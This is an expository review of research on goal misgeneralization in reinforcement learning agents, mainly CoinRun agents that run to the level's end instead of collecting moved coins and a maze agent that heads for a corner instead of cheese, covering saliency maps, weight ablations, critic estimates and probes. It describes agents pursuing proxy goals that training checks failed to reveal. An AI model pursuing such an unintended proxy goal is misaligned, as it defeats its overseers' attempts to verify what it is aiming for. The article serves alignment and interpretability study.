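Researchers have often skipped this kind of check when using saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of a screen that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents based on such maps and found further experimental evidence for only three. They tested one popular claim, that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The map was bright around the tunnel at first, but when they mirrored the bricks to move the tunnel, the map was not bright around its new position.

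The same limitation applies to *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025), which compares five CoinRun agents trained with different algorithms, including PPO, the older DQN method and ICM, which adds a reward for encountering surprising things. The heat maps covered 37.6 percent of the screen for the ICM agent, 31.5 percent for PPO and 28.1 percent for DQN. During training, the ICM agent's maps came to highlight platform edges and collectible objects, while the DQN agent's maps stayed diffuse.

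Pandev's results suggest that the training method affects which parts of the screen influence a CoinRun agent, but they do not reveal its goal. Pandev did not alter the objects or the networks, and each agent trained for only a million steps on ten levels, few enough to memorize. Beylier, Selder and colleagues point out in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a summary of such maps cannot by itself show that the policy uses the highlighted features, and they combine theirs with tests of behaviour.

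### Removing a direction from the weights

The 2020 researchers ran a behavioural test of their hazard features. They edited the network by hand to make the agent "blind" to buzzsaws in one case and to left-moving enemies in another, then counted its deaths by cause.

The edit removes one NMF direction from what the next convolutional layer receives. If v is the direction, written as a list of 32 channel weights, the matrix

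P = I − vvᵀ / |v|²

removes the part of any activation pattern that lies along v and keeps the rest. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a pattern unchanged, and |v|² is the sum of the squared weights.

Take two channels and the direction v = (2, 1), so that |v|² = 5. Then

P = [ 0.2  −0.4 ; −0.4  0.8 ]

A patch with activations (4, 2) is twice v, and P turns it into (0, 0). A patch with activations (3, 4) contains the same amount of v, so P subtracts (4, 2) and leaves (−1, 2).

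The researchers multiplied the next layer's weights by P once, instead of changing the activations at every step. Suppose a filter in that layer has weights (0.5, 1) for the two channels. For the second patch, it gives 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 5.5. Multiplying its weights by P gives (−0.3, 0.6), and its output becomes −0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 1.5, the same as the original filter would give for (−1, 2). For the first patch, the edited filter gives 0.

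The directions in the CoinRun network were close to single channels. If v is (1, 0), P deletes the first channel, so each edit cut roughly one of the 32 channels off from the next layer.

The researchers tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. For comparison, they ran the original agent on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, grouped by what it hit.

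| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as frequent, while deaths from enemies hardly changed. This suggests the edit didn't make the agent clumsier in general, since a clumsier agent should also have run into enemies more often. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies raised deaths from those enemies about 29-fold and left buzzsaw deaths unchanged. Deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 percent. The researchers note that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have failed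 to detect some of them while they were still moving left.

These results are better evidence about the policy than attribution to the value estimate could be, because the edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, and the edits changed how the agent played. The results also support the labels "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left", since each edit mainly affected how the agent handled the hazard in its label.

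The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It failed 0.37 percent of levels because of buzzsaws before the edit, 12.76 percent after it, and 32.20 percent when it could not see them at all. The edit thus produced about 39 percent of the effect of full invisibility. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50 percent, but the researchers could not go further without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

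Both reported edits concern hazards, and neither removes the coin direction. Hazards are easier to test because an agent that overlooks a buzzsaw tends to run into it, and the game records what killed it. On ordinary levels, an agent that cannot detect the coin but keeps running right will still touch the coin at the end, so its completion rate might hardly fall even if the original agent had been aiming for the coin. A useful test of removing the coin direction would need to place the coin away from the right-hand end and record where the agent goes as well as whether it survives.

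## What the CoinRun agent pursues when the coin is moved

Moving the coin shows whether an agent aims for it or simply runs right. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported the first such test. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a later version of that work with added experiments on the critic.

The agent trained with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 ordinary levels and was then tested on new levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. It usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

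In their counts, the researchers distinguished failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, from failures of objective, in which it missed the coin but reached the end. Only failures of objective are much use for identifying the agent's goal, since a fall into a pit doesn't show where the agent was heading.

### Coins collected by accident

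An agent that runs right will hit some coins because they lie in its path, so collecting a coin is not by itself evidence that the agent was aiming for it. To estimate how often the agent hits coins by accident, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible. The share of invisible coins it missed is the share that an equally skilled agent would miss if it ignored coins.

The agents missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones. The difference could reflect a weak tendency to go for coins, or something less purposeful, such as a habit of jumping when something yellow appears. Either way, it is a slight exaggeration to say that these agents ignore the coin.

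Agents in a replication did not collect the extra coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained CoinRun agents with another reinforcement learning algorithm, V-MPO, and averaged the results of 10 training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that almost all their successes on moved-coin levels were accidental. The two studies used different algorithms, networks and scoring, and it is unclear which difference explains the different results.

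The original agent has no memory, so once a coin has scrolled off the screen, the agent has no information that it passed one. Its failure to turn back is therefore weak evidence that it does not pursue coins. The agents in the replication had memory and behaved the same way. *coinrun videos*, a page of randomly selected recordings, describes the agent going to the end of the level and the episode eventually running out of time with no reward.

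The five-layer network that researchers analyzed in 2020 ignores the coin too. When the researchers who ran the original test tried the published network on moved-coin levels, it went to the right-hand end of the level unless it bumped into the coin by accident. They gave no counts to compare with an invisible-coin baseline. The network's coin direction responds to coins and usually raised the value estimate on training levels, but it did not make the agent go and get them.

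### How much variation it takes to change the goal

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of levels, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the agents ran past it to the end of the level. Random placement in 2 percent of training levels cut these failures to about a third. Capability failures became more frequent, however, so the agents did not always collect the coin when they avoided running past it.

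It is surprising that 2 percent is enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent. Scale the reward so that every level is worth between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels on which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so its average loss is at most

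α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α

In practice, training does not find the best policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it can stop at one that pursues the proxy.

In CoinRun, the loss is even smaller than α because an agent that runs right hits some coins anyway. If it misses 40 percent of randomly placed coins, and 2 percent of levels place the coin randomly, then it misses the coin in 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 of all levels, or less than one in a hundred. A loss of that size is easy to overlook if you look only at the training score, but it was enough to change what the agents did.

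The strong effect is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that the proxy can survive training, not which solutions the learning algorithm favours. One likely reason for the effect is that PPO learns from the gap between what the critic predicted and what happened. When the agent reaches the end of a level and finds no coin, it gets no reward even though the critic had just predicted almost certain success. A few of these large errors could outweigh many routine levels where the predictions were accurate. The experiment did not test this explanation.

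Shah and colleagues instead let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training, so it was often not at the very end. The agents then collected coins anywhere in the level, including the first 80 percent, where they had never seen one. The coin is therefore not too small or too hard for such a network to learn to pursue.

These two results do not give a general rule for how much variation is enough. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a problem of predicting what an agent will pursue in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained. It covers agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 changed environments.

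### What the critic values

The tests so far concern the actor, which chooses the moves. The critic might still assign higher value to images that show the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The average was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

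If the critic had learned that coins give reward, its value estimate should have risen sharply when a coin appeared. For an agent that is certain to survive and is 200 steps from the end of the level, a discount of 0.999 per step makes a reward at the end worth 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82 of its full value. If a coin then appears 20 steps ahead, the correct estimate rises to 0.98. A jump of that size in the middle of a level should be easy to see in averages over hundreds of images.

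Separating the coin from the end wall helps show how much each contributes to the critic's value estimate, which was unclear when they appeared together. With the two apart, the averages are consistent with a critic whose estimate depends almost entirely on the end of the level. However, this result is for the deeper network of Langosco and colleagues, and the five-layer network of 2020 may weight the two differently.

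Averaging can also hide effects, since a coin might raise the critic's estimate on some screens and lower it on others. The Crafter experiments by Naderi and colleagues avoid this by comparing estimates for altered versions of the same game state. Their critic had learned, for example, that water is worth more when the agent is thirsty and that a plant has to be ripe before the agent eats it. Critics trained with PPO can therefore learn when an object matters. But an agent playing Crafter comes across water both when it is thirsty and when it is not, whereas the CoinRun agent only encountered coins at the end of levels during training. The CoinRun critic's insensitivity to coins therefore probably comes more from its training levels than from a general weakness of critics.

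Langosco and colleagues made saliency maps from the gradient of the estimate with respect to the pixels, to see which parts of the end-of-level screen raise the estimate. They averaged each map over the three colours, divided it by its largest value and blurred it. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, both on training levels and on levels with a moved coin. Enemies and buzzsaws sometimes stood out too.

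The maps are weaker evidence than the averages. The signs of the effects made little sense, since buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, so the researchers looked only at the size of the effects. A gradient can also be a poor guide to what would happen if the whole object were gone. The researchers concluded only that the wall seems more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat. This is consistent with a single episode they had examined earlier, in which the estimate may have responded to the coin but rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

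### Walking through the end wall

So far, the goal "get to the end of the level" fits both the actor and the critic. To distinguish the actor's goal from the critic's, Langosco and colleagues let the character walk through the end wall. An agent trying to get to the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time.

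In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. The agent then left that spot and did not return, even though the critic's estimate was lower elsewhere.

The agent passed the wall in all 114 episodes, which suggests that it rarely stops there. If it stopped in 2.6 percent of episodes, the chance of 114 passages in a row would be only about 5 percent, assuming independent episodes.

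The actor and critic can disagree because the actor does not use the critic's estimates when it chooses a move. In training, moving right from the spot beside the wall brought the agent to the coin and ended the level, so the actor never learned to stop at that spot. The critic had never received a screen from beyond the wall, so its lower estimates there may just be its response to unfamiliar images. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the actor does not aim for the wall than that the critic consistently values the wall more than the area beyond it.

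Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic's value estimate depends on the wall, which coincides with the coin only in training, and the actor moves in a direction that leads to the wall only if the wall is solid. They point out that an agent could pursue the wrong thing even if its critic had learned the correct values, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check an agent's goal by inspecting its value function.

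Three goal labels fit this one network. "Get the coin" fits everything the agent does on training levels, "get to the end wall" fits the critic's estimates, and "move right" fits what the actor does when the wall no longer stops it. Koch and colleagues had proposed that an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not the network represents the goal anywhere. By this standard "move right" is the best label, because only that label predicts that the agent will walk through the wall.

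Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a standard CoinRun agent ask a second agent for help on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. They had trained the second agent on such levels. In one version of the experiment, the first agent asked for help when it was uncertain, meaning that the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. It asked most often at the far right wall, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level.

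Trinh and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation of the uncertainty, that the agent realizes there is no coin at the wall. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended as soon as the agent touched the coin there, so it never learned what to do next. It may even have been uncertain only about how to move right, such as whether to walk or jump. In any case, the misplaced coin, though obvious to a human, hardly affected the actor's choices.

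### How well "move right" fits

If the agent merely moves right, a crude program that moves right should collect about as many coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues made this comparison in *CoinRun* (2023). They trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues did and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Their baseline agent picks at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, without using the screen image.

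The table also includes two agents that Armstrong and colleagues built with ACE, a proprietary algorithm. ACE used screens from 50 moved-coin levels, without any reward information, to produce two possible reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. The "prudent" agent tries to satisfy both. For the other agent, a person chose the coin reward function, and the agent trained on it for 100,000 more steps.

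| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (percent) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, random rightward moves | 55.50 |
| Standard agent | 59.13 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42 |
| ACE agent aiming for the coin | 71.70 |

The baseline, a program that receives no visual input, gets the coin in more than half of the levels, so the standard agent's 59 percent isn't evidence that it pursues the coin. The standard agent leads the baseline by 3.63 percentage points, less than a quarter of the ACE agent's lead. This lead is unlikely to be luck, because chance would typically shift the difference by only about 0.3 points if the baseline also played 50,000 levels.

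Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's lead could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the two agents differ in both their skills and their possible goals. To get a coin, an agent has to survive until it reaches the coin's position and then has to touch it:

share of coins collected = share of coins reached × share of those touched

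If the standard agent reached 95 percent of the coins and the blind baseline reached 70 percent, they would have to touch about 62 and 79 percent of those coins, respectively, to match the scores in the table. With these hypothetical figures, the standard agent is less likely than the baseline to touch a coin it reaches, perhaps because it jumps over coins while clearing obstacles. With other figures that also fit its 3.63-point lead, the standard agent could be slightly more likely to touch a coin it reaches.

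The invisible coin is a better baseline for this purpose because it compares an agent with itself, which keeps its skills the same. Langosco and colleagues' agents also showed a hint of attraction to the coin in that comparison, but not in this one. The scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from the earlier ones, and that one of the earlier paper's authors attributed this to a different baseline and found their scoring reasonable.

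In one level, the standard agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin is still visible behind it, to the left. Lack of memory cannot explain this, since the current image contains everything the agent would need. In the same level, the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin. It had only 100,000 steps of training on the new reward function, compared with the 200 million steps that produced the standard agent, so the skills needed to fetch the coin were probably there already. This matters because Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could achieve the intended goal after a little extra training.

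In another level, "move right" doesn't describe what the standard agent does. The coin lies at an edge with monsters just behind it, and the agent stays on the left. The ACE agent jumps straight to the coin, which ends the level before the monsters can reach it. To cover the standard agent's behaviour here, the label has to include avoiding monsters, even when that means not moving right at all.

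## Whether the CoinRun agent represents the coin

An agent that runs past a coin may not have detected it, or may have detected it without having learned to respond to it. Researchers disagree about which is true of CoinRun agents. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found that a direction in layer 2b of the five-layer network responds to coins. In 2024, Trinh and colleagues concluded that their agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

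### The same tools on levels with moved coins

In the 2020 results, coins contributed positively to the value estimate on training levels. This puzzled Koch and colleagues once they knew that CoinRun agents ignore misplaced coins. Either the critic valued the coin while the actor ignored it, or both ignored it when it was somewhere new. To find out which, they applied the published tools to levels with randomly placed coins.

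The coin generally no longer made a positive contribution. On ordinary levels, one direction had clearly picked out coins. On the changed levels, coins were among the strongest examples for several directions, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no direction seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The researchers concluded that the network was sensitive to coins in some context-dependent way, but considered the results inconclusive.

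The network's design makes such a dependence possible. A filter in the first layer is 7 pixels wide, and pooling extends this to 8 and halves the grid. The next two layers have filters 5 positions wide, so each adds 4 steps of 2 pixels, or 8 pixels. An activation in layer 2b therefore depends on a patch 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 pixels wide. This is more than a third of the screen's width, enough to include both a coin and the end wall beside it. The two always appeared together in training, so a detector that needed both would have worked there. The background shape that the network once mistook for a coin was also next to a wall.

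### Hilton's objections

Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the 2020 study, replied to these results in an online discussion. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but pointed out several problems with the feature analysis.

The network had learned on the original CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which has no speed squares in the corner. On Procgen screens, the coin direction loses one of its usual inputs, and the network may treat whatever fills the corner as a speed. Some of the difference in the features could therefore be unrelated to the coin's position. The 2020 study released networks trained on each version, which could be used to check this.

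Hilton also noted that the researchers had used the changed levels both to choose the directions and to measure their contributions. NMF keeps only a few directions, and a coin direction with a smaller contribution might not be among them. In a made-up example, a coin channel contributes 0.03 to the value estimate in 100 patches out of 10,000, and a platform channel contributes 0.01 in 500 others. Dropping the coin channel would add 100 × 0.03² = 0.09 to the squared error, and dropping the platform channel would add 500 × 0.01² = 0.05, so NMF would keep the coin channel if it could keep only one. If each moved coin contributed 0.02 instead, dropping the coin channel would add only 0.04. NMF would then keep the platform channel, and the coin would be missing from the list of features even though each coin still contributed twice as much as each platform.

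The 2020 tools from Hilton and colleagues displayed contributions that the chosen directions missed as an extra "residual" feature, which was often large on unusual screens. A coin in the middle of a level is unusual for this network, so some of the coin's contribution could have ended up in the residual.

Even a real drop in the coin's contribution could have two causes, because integrated gradients multiplies an activation by the value estimate's average sensitivity to it. If the contribution falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the activation may have fallen from 2 to 0.5 while the sensitivity stayed at 0.02, which would mean that the layers up to 2b detect the moved coin less strongly. Or the activation may have stayed at 2 while the sensitivity fell from 0.02 to 0.005, which would mean that the network detects the coin as well as before but the later layers use it less. A critic that raises its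 estimate only when a coin and the end wall appear together would produce the second pattern. Hilton suspected a mixture of both causes.

Finally, he said that displaying a feature's extreme examples can make it look purer than it is, so the several directions with coins among their top examples may not all be coin detectors.

Hilton proposed choosing the directions on unmodified levels and then measuring their contributions on levels with moved coins. This keeps the coin direction in the analysis however small its contribution becomes. Also recording its activation at the coin's position would show whether the network's detection of the coin had changed or only its later use of that information. The test should use the version of the game the network trained on, to isolate the effect of moving the coin. Nobody appears to have reported this experiment. Langosco and colleagues instead compared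 average value estimates and found that a visible coin did not affect them. Those averages came from a deeper network and do not show what its early layers detect.

### Learning when to ask for help

The claim that the agent does not represent the coin comes from a study by Trinh and colleagues, who let a CoinRun agent request help from an expert agent. Requests based on uncertainty mostly came too late, after the agent had missed the coin, so the researchers tried an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD. It learns to map ordinary examples close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. One version used the raw screen, and another used the activations in the agent's penultimate layer, the last one before the action probabilities. If that layer represented the coin, a coin in the middle of a level might produce a high anomaly score. The researchers found no link between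 the coin appearing mid-level and the requests for help. Neither version clearly beat calling the expert at random moments.

They trained two more helpers with PPO, this time directly on moved-coin levels, to see how much better a helper could do. At every step, these helpers chose whether the original agent or the expert would act. Both did far better than the earlier methods, and better than the expert playing alone. The table shows how often each called the expert.

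| What the helper receives | Requests with a coin present (percent) | Requests with no coin present (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw screen image | 11.4 | 0 |
| Agent's penultimate layer | 6.1 | 13.4 |

The helper that received raw images called the expert only when there was a coin. The other helper tended to call the expert near ledges, where the agent must decide whether and how far to jump. A considerable share of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so this worked well without detecting coins. Trinh and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent's internal representations do not capture the coin. They suggested that PPO fails to represent things that are not immediately relevant to reward.

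That last suggestion is too broad, because PPO also trained the five-layer network with the coin direction. The helper experiment still provides some evidence about the penultimate layer. The two helpers had the same task and learning algorithm, but only the one with access to the pixels used the coin. If the coin had been as easy to read from the penultimate layer as from the screen, both would probably have used it.

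But a helper can fail to use information available to it. The ledge strategy already did better than the expert alone, which left less to gain from learning about coins. The helper may have learned to use ledges as a proxy for coins, much as the original agent learned to move right. The anomaly detector's failure is even weaker evidence, because the version that received the raw screen, which does contain the coin, was not much use either. Trinh and colleagues thought the coin might occupy too few pixels.

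The second helper called the expert less than half as often when a coin was present, so the percentages do not establish that its choices are independent of the coin either. Screens with coins may contain fewer of the ledges that prompt a request, but the penultimate layer may also encode some information about the coin. Comparing the same screen with and without its coin would show whether the coin itself affects the choice, because everything else would stay the same.

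*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025), a follow-up benchmark, compared 23 ways of training such helpers in 19 environments, including Procgen games. The helpers fell well short of the best possible performance, which the researchers attributed to the simple kinds of policies the methods used. This is another reason not to blame the agent's representations alone, although the researchers did not measure whether the agents represented coins.

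### What can get lost between layers

Even if the coin were completely absent from the penultimate layer, earlier layers could still represent it. In the five-layer network, information passes through each layer in turn, and a later layer cannot recover what an earlier one has discarded. If I stands for the amount of information a layer carries about the coin, then

I(screen) ≥ I(layer 2b) ≥ I(penultimate layer)

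Two more convolutional layers and two dense layers sit between layer 2b and the outputs. They only need to keep information that helps the network choose actions and estimate value. On training levels, a coin at the end adds little information beyond what the end wall provides, so discarding it would barely hurt performance.

Measurements on a maze agent show how much probe results can differ between layers. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained linear probes on an agent that had learned to find cheese. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of a layer's activations with a threshold. The probes had to distinguish 2,000 mazes with the cheese on one particular square from 2,000 mazes with no cheese. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the share of cheese mazes that a probe finds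 with the share of its "cheese" answers that are correct.

| Where the probe reads | F1 score (percent) |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 99.88 |
| Output of the last residual block | 100.00 |
| Last hidden layer | 68.36 |
| Action outputs, before conversion to probabilities | 81.20 |
| Value output | 2.73 |

Probes can detect the cheese almost perfectly up to the end of the convolutional layers, but much less well afterwards. Half the mazes contain cheese, so a probe that always answered "cheese" would have an F1 score of 67 percent. The drop in the last hidden layer is therefore larger than it looks. Someone who had tested only that layer might have concluded that this agent does not represent the cheese, although it learned to find cheese.

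That conclusion would be wrong even for the last hidden layer. In networks of this type, the action outputs before conversion are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations. Any weighted sum of the outputs is also a weighted sum of those activations, so a linear probe on the hidden layer can read anything that a linear probe can read from the outputs. Since one probe scored 81 percent on the outputs, some probe could score at least that on the hidden layer, and the one that scored 68 percent must have missed information the layer contained. The helper that read the CoinRun agent's penultimate layer could have missed the coin in the same way.

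The maze results do not show what a CoinRun agent's layers contain. The maze agent needed the cheese's position to choose its moves, whereas a CoinRun agent trained on ordinary levels could succeed without tracking the coin, so information about the coin may fade more completely or never form as clearly. Running similar probes on a CoinRun agent, using screens that differ only in whether they contain a coin, would answer the question directly.

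### Readings that fit the evidence

The two conclusions may conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different agents. Hilton and colleagues examined a five-layer network that they had simplified to make it easier to interpret and trained on the original game. Trinh and colleagues trained their own agent on the Procgen version. That agent might have no clear coin feature in any layer, which would not contradict the finding that the five-layer network has one.

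Another possibility is that both agents detect coins in their early layers and discard most of that information later. This would explain the coin direction in layer 2b, the ledge strategy of the helper that read the penultimate layer, and the way the agents run past coins. It would also fit the loss of positive attribution on levels where the coin was moved, if the later layers use information about the coin only when the end wall is there too.

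Alternatively, the early layers may detect something narrower than a coin, such as a coin beside a wall. Moving the coin would then weaken the detection itself, and different directions might respond to coins in different surroundings, as they seemed to in Koch and colleagues' analysis. Hilton's experiment could distinguish the two explanations, because the coin direction would respond weakly to moved coins under this one and strongly under the previous one.

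Some information about the coin may even reach the actor. The agents that Langosco and colleagues tested missed visible coins a little less often than invisible ones. Unless this was due to chance, making the coin visible changed some of their actions. This weak influence is compatible with ledges being more useful to the helper.

The ACE agent that Armstrong and colleagues built pursued coins after only brief retraining with a coin reward, but this is only weak evidence that the standard agent represents the coin. The result would be easier to explain if the ACE agent's network could already detect coins, though a network might also learn to recognize a simple yellow object quickly. The ACE agent also received the two most recent images instead of one.

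## When the maze agent goes to the cheese and when to the corner

In a maze version of the moved-coin test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so they described its goal as "navigating to the upper right corner". Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit the idea for this test to Evan Hubinger.

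That label does not fit the network with *n* = 5, which trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. Mini and colleagues tested it on mazes where the cheese and the corner lay in different directions, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. "Get the cheese" fits this network better, but is still wrong in more than a quarter of these mazes. In one maze, the mouse was just three squares from the cheese but went to the top right. In another, it settled well below the corner region and reached neither target. Mini and colleagues at first dismissed cases like the second as exceptions, but later concluded that the two labels were too simple to describe the agent's goals.

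### Predicting the outcome from the maze

Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and let the agent play each one once. They discarded mazes without a decision square, the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. In those mazes, the cheese is on the way to the corner, so both labels predict the same moves. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in its training region, because they wanted to study unfamiliar situations. That left 5,239 mazes.

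They then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Of the eleven features they tried, ten were distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner, measured both in a straight line and along the corridors. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom left of the grid.

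Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4 percent of the time. Six features each predicted the outcome more accurately than this on their own, and the best was right 77.5 percent of the time. All six measure how far the cheese is from the corner or from the decision square, and the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when that distance was greater. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not improve predictions by itself.

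The researchers settled on three features:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

Here p is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, a is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, b is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and c is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Mini and colleagues fitted the equation to 80 percent of the mazes and tested it on the rest. Over ten random splits, it was right 82.4 percent of the time on average, with almost two fifths fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". None of these features would have helped if the agent chose its destination without regard to the maze.

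The coefficients cannot apply to distances measured in maze squares. Cheese outside the training region is at least 5 squares from the corner and at least one step from the decision square, so the right-hand side would be at most

1.355 − 1.405 × 5 − 0.577 − 0.516 = −6.76

and the agent would have a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the cheese in even the most favourable maze. The numbers do make sense if each distance is standardized, meaning that it is given as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. If the distances are also roughly bell-shaped, the equation's average prediction comes to about 71 percent, which matches what the agent did.

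If the distances are standardized, a maze with the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner than average, and the other two distances average, gives a right-hand side of 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05. Then p = 1 / (1 + e^0.05), or 49 percent. If the cheese is instead one standard deviation closer to the corner than average, p is 94 percent.

The equation only separates mazes where the agent reached the cheese from all the others. It counts going to the corner and getting stuck halfway as the same outcome, so it is more informative about when the agent pursues cheese than about what it pursues otherwise.

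### Distances that rise and fall together

Many of these distances are closely related, which makes their coefficients hard to interpret. The variance inflation factor measures the problem:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features account for. Mini and colleagues treated values above 4 as a warning. Among the six useful features, the highest value was 108, for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square. The other five features account for 99 percent of its variation, mainly because one of them is the distance from the cheese to the 5-by-5 region in that corner. As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, the regression can divide the joint effect of such a pair in many ways, and may even give one of them the wrong sign.

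The researchers therefore checked which coefficients kept their signs. All six are negative when each feature is used alone. When the researchers used all six together, on 2,000 random splits of the data, only the three in the equation stayed negative throughout. (The paper prints one of these coefficients as 0.523, but an earlier blog post about the same regression has −0.523, which fits the paper's own description.)

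The paper and the post report different results for a second check, which used 200 random subsets of the features. According to the paper, none of the three coefficients ever changed sign. Peli, who did the team's statistical work and wrote the post, reports "a few sign flips" for the distance from the cheese to the corner. Some flips would not be surprising in subsets that also contained that feature's near-duplicate.

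Leaving out features shows how much each one adds to the equation.

| Features used | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4 |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9 |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9 |
| Without straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7 |
| Only straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 77.3 |

The cheese's distance from the corner clearly matters most. Leaving out either measure of how far the cheese is from the decision square lowers the regression's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but leaving out both lowers it by about five. The two measures have a correlation of 0.886, so either can largely replace the other in the regression, which therefore doesn't reliably show which one affects the agent.

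Edited mazes provide better evidence about how the number of steps to the cheese affects the agent's choice. When the team rearranged walls to lengthen the walk from the decision square to the cheese, while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the agent reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese.

The edits also help to rule out the explanation that the agent reaches the cheese less often on longer routes only because it samples its moves and so has more chances to go wrong. If it made the right move 98 percent of the time and one mistake ended the attempt, it would complete a 5-step route 90 percent of the time and a 30-step route only 55 percent of the time, even if its tendency to head for the cheese were the same in both cases. With the edited mazes, the team looked at the probability of the first move towards the cheese, which does not depend on later mistakes.

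### Why straight-line distance is surprising

Being close to the cheese in a straight line doesn't help a mouse that has to follow corridors. Discounting depends only on the number of steps, so an agent weighing a fixed reward for cheese against a fixed reward for the corner should treat cheese 20 steps away the same whether the straight-line distance is 2 squares or 20.

Even the effect of path length seems too large to come from discounting alone. With the usual discount of 0.999 per step, cheese 5 steps away is worth 99.5 percent of its full value, and cheese 30 steps away is worth 97 percent. A difference that small would only change the choice of an agent that valued the two destinations almost equally.

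Straight-line distance may have an effect because information about the cheese takes several convolutional layers to spread across the image. Cheese that is close on the screen could therefore influence the mouse's move more easily, even if the route to it is long.

However, the evidence for this effect is weak. Mini and colleagues state in the main text of their paper that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, but Peli is more cautious in an earlier post. Edits meant to change only the straight-line distance were hard to make and gave mixed results. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out of the equation did not reduce its accuracy, although the other main patterns reappeared.

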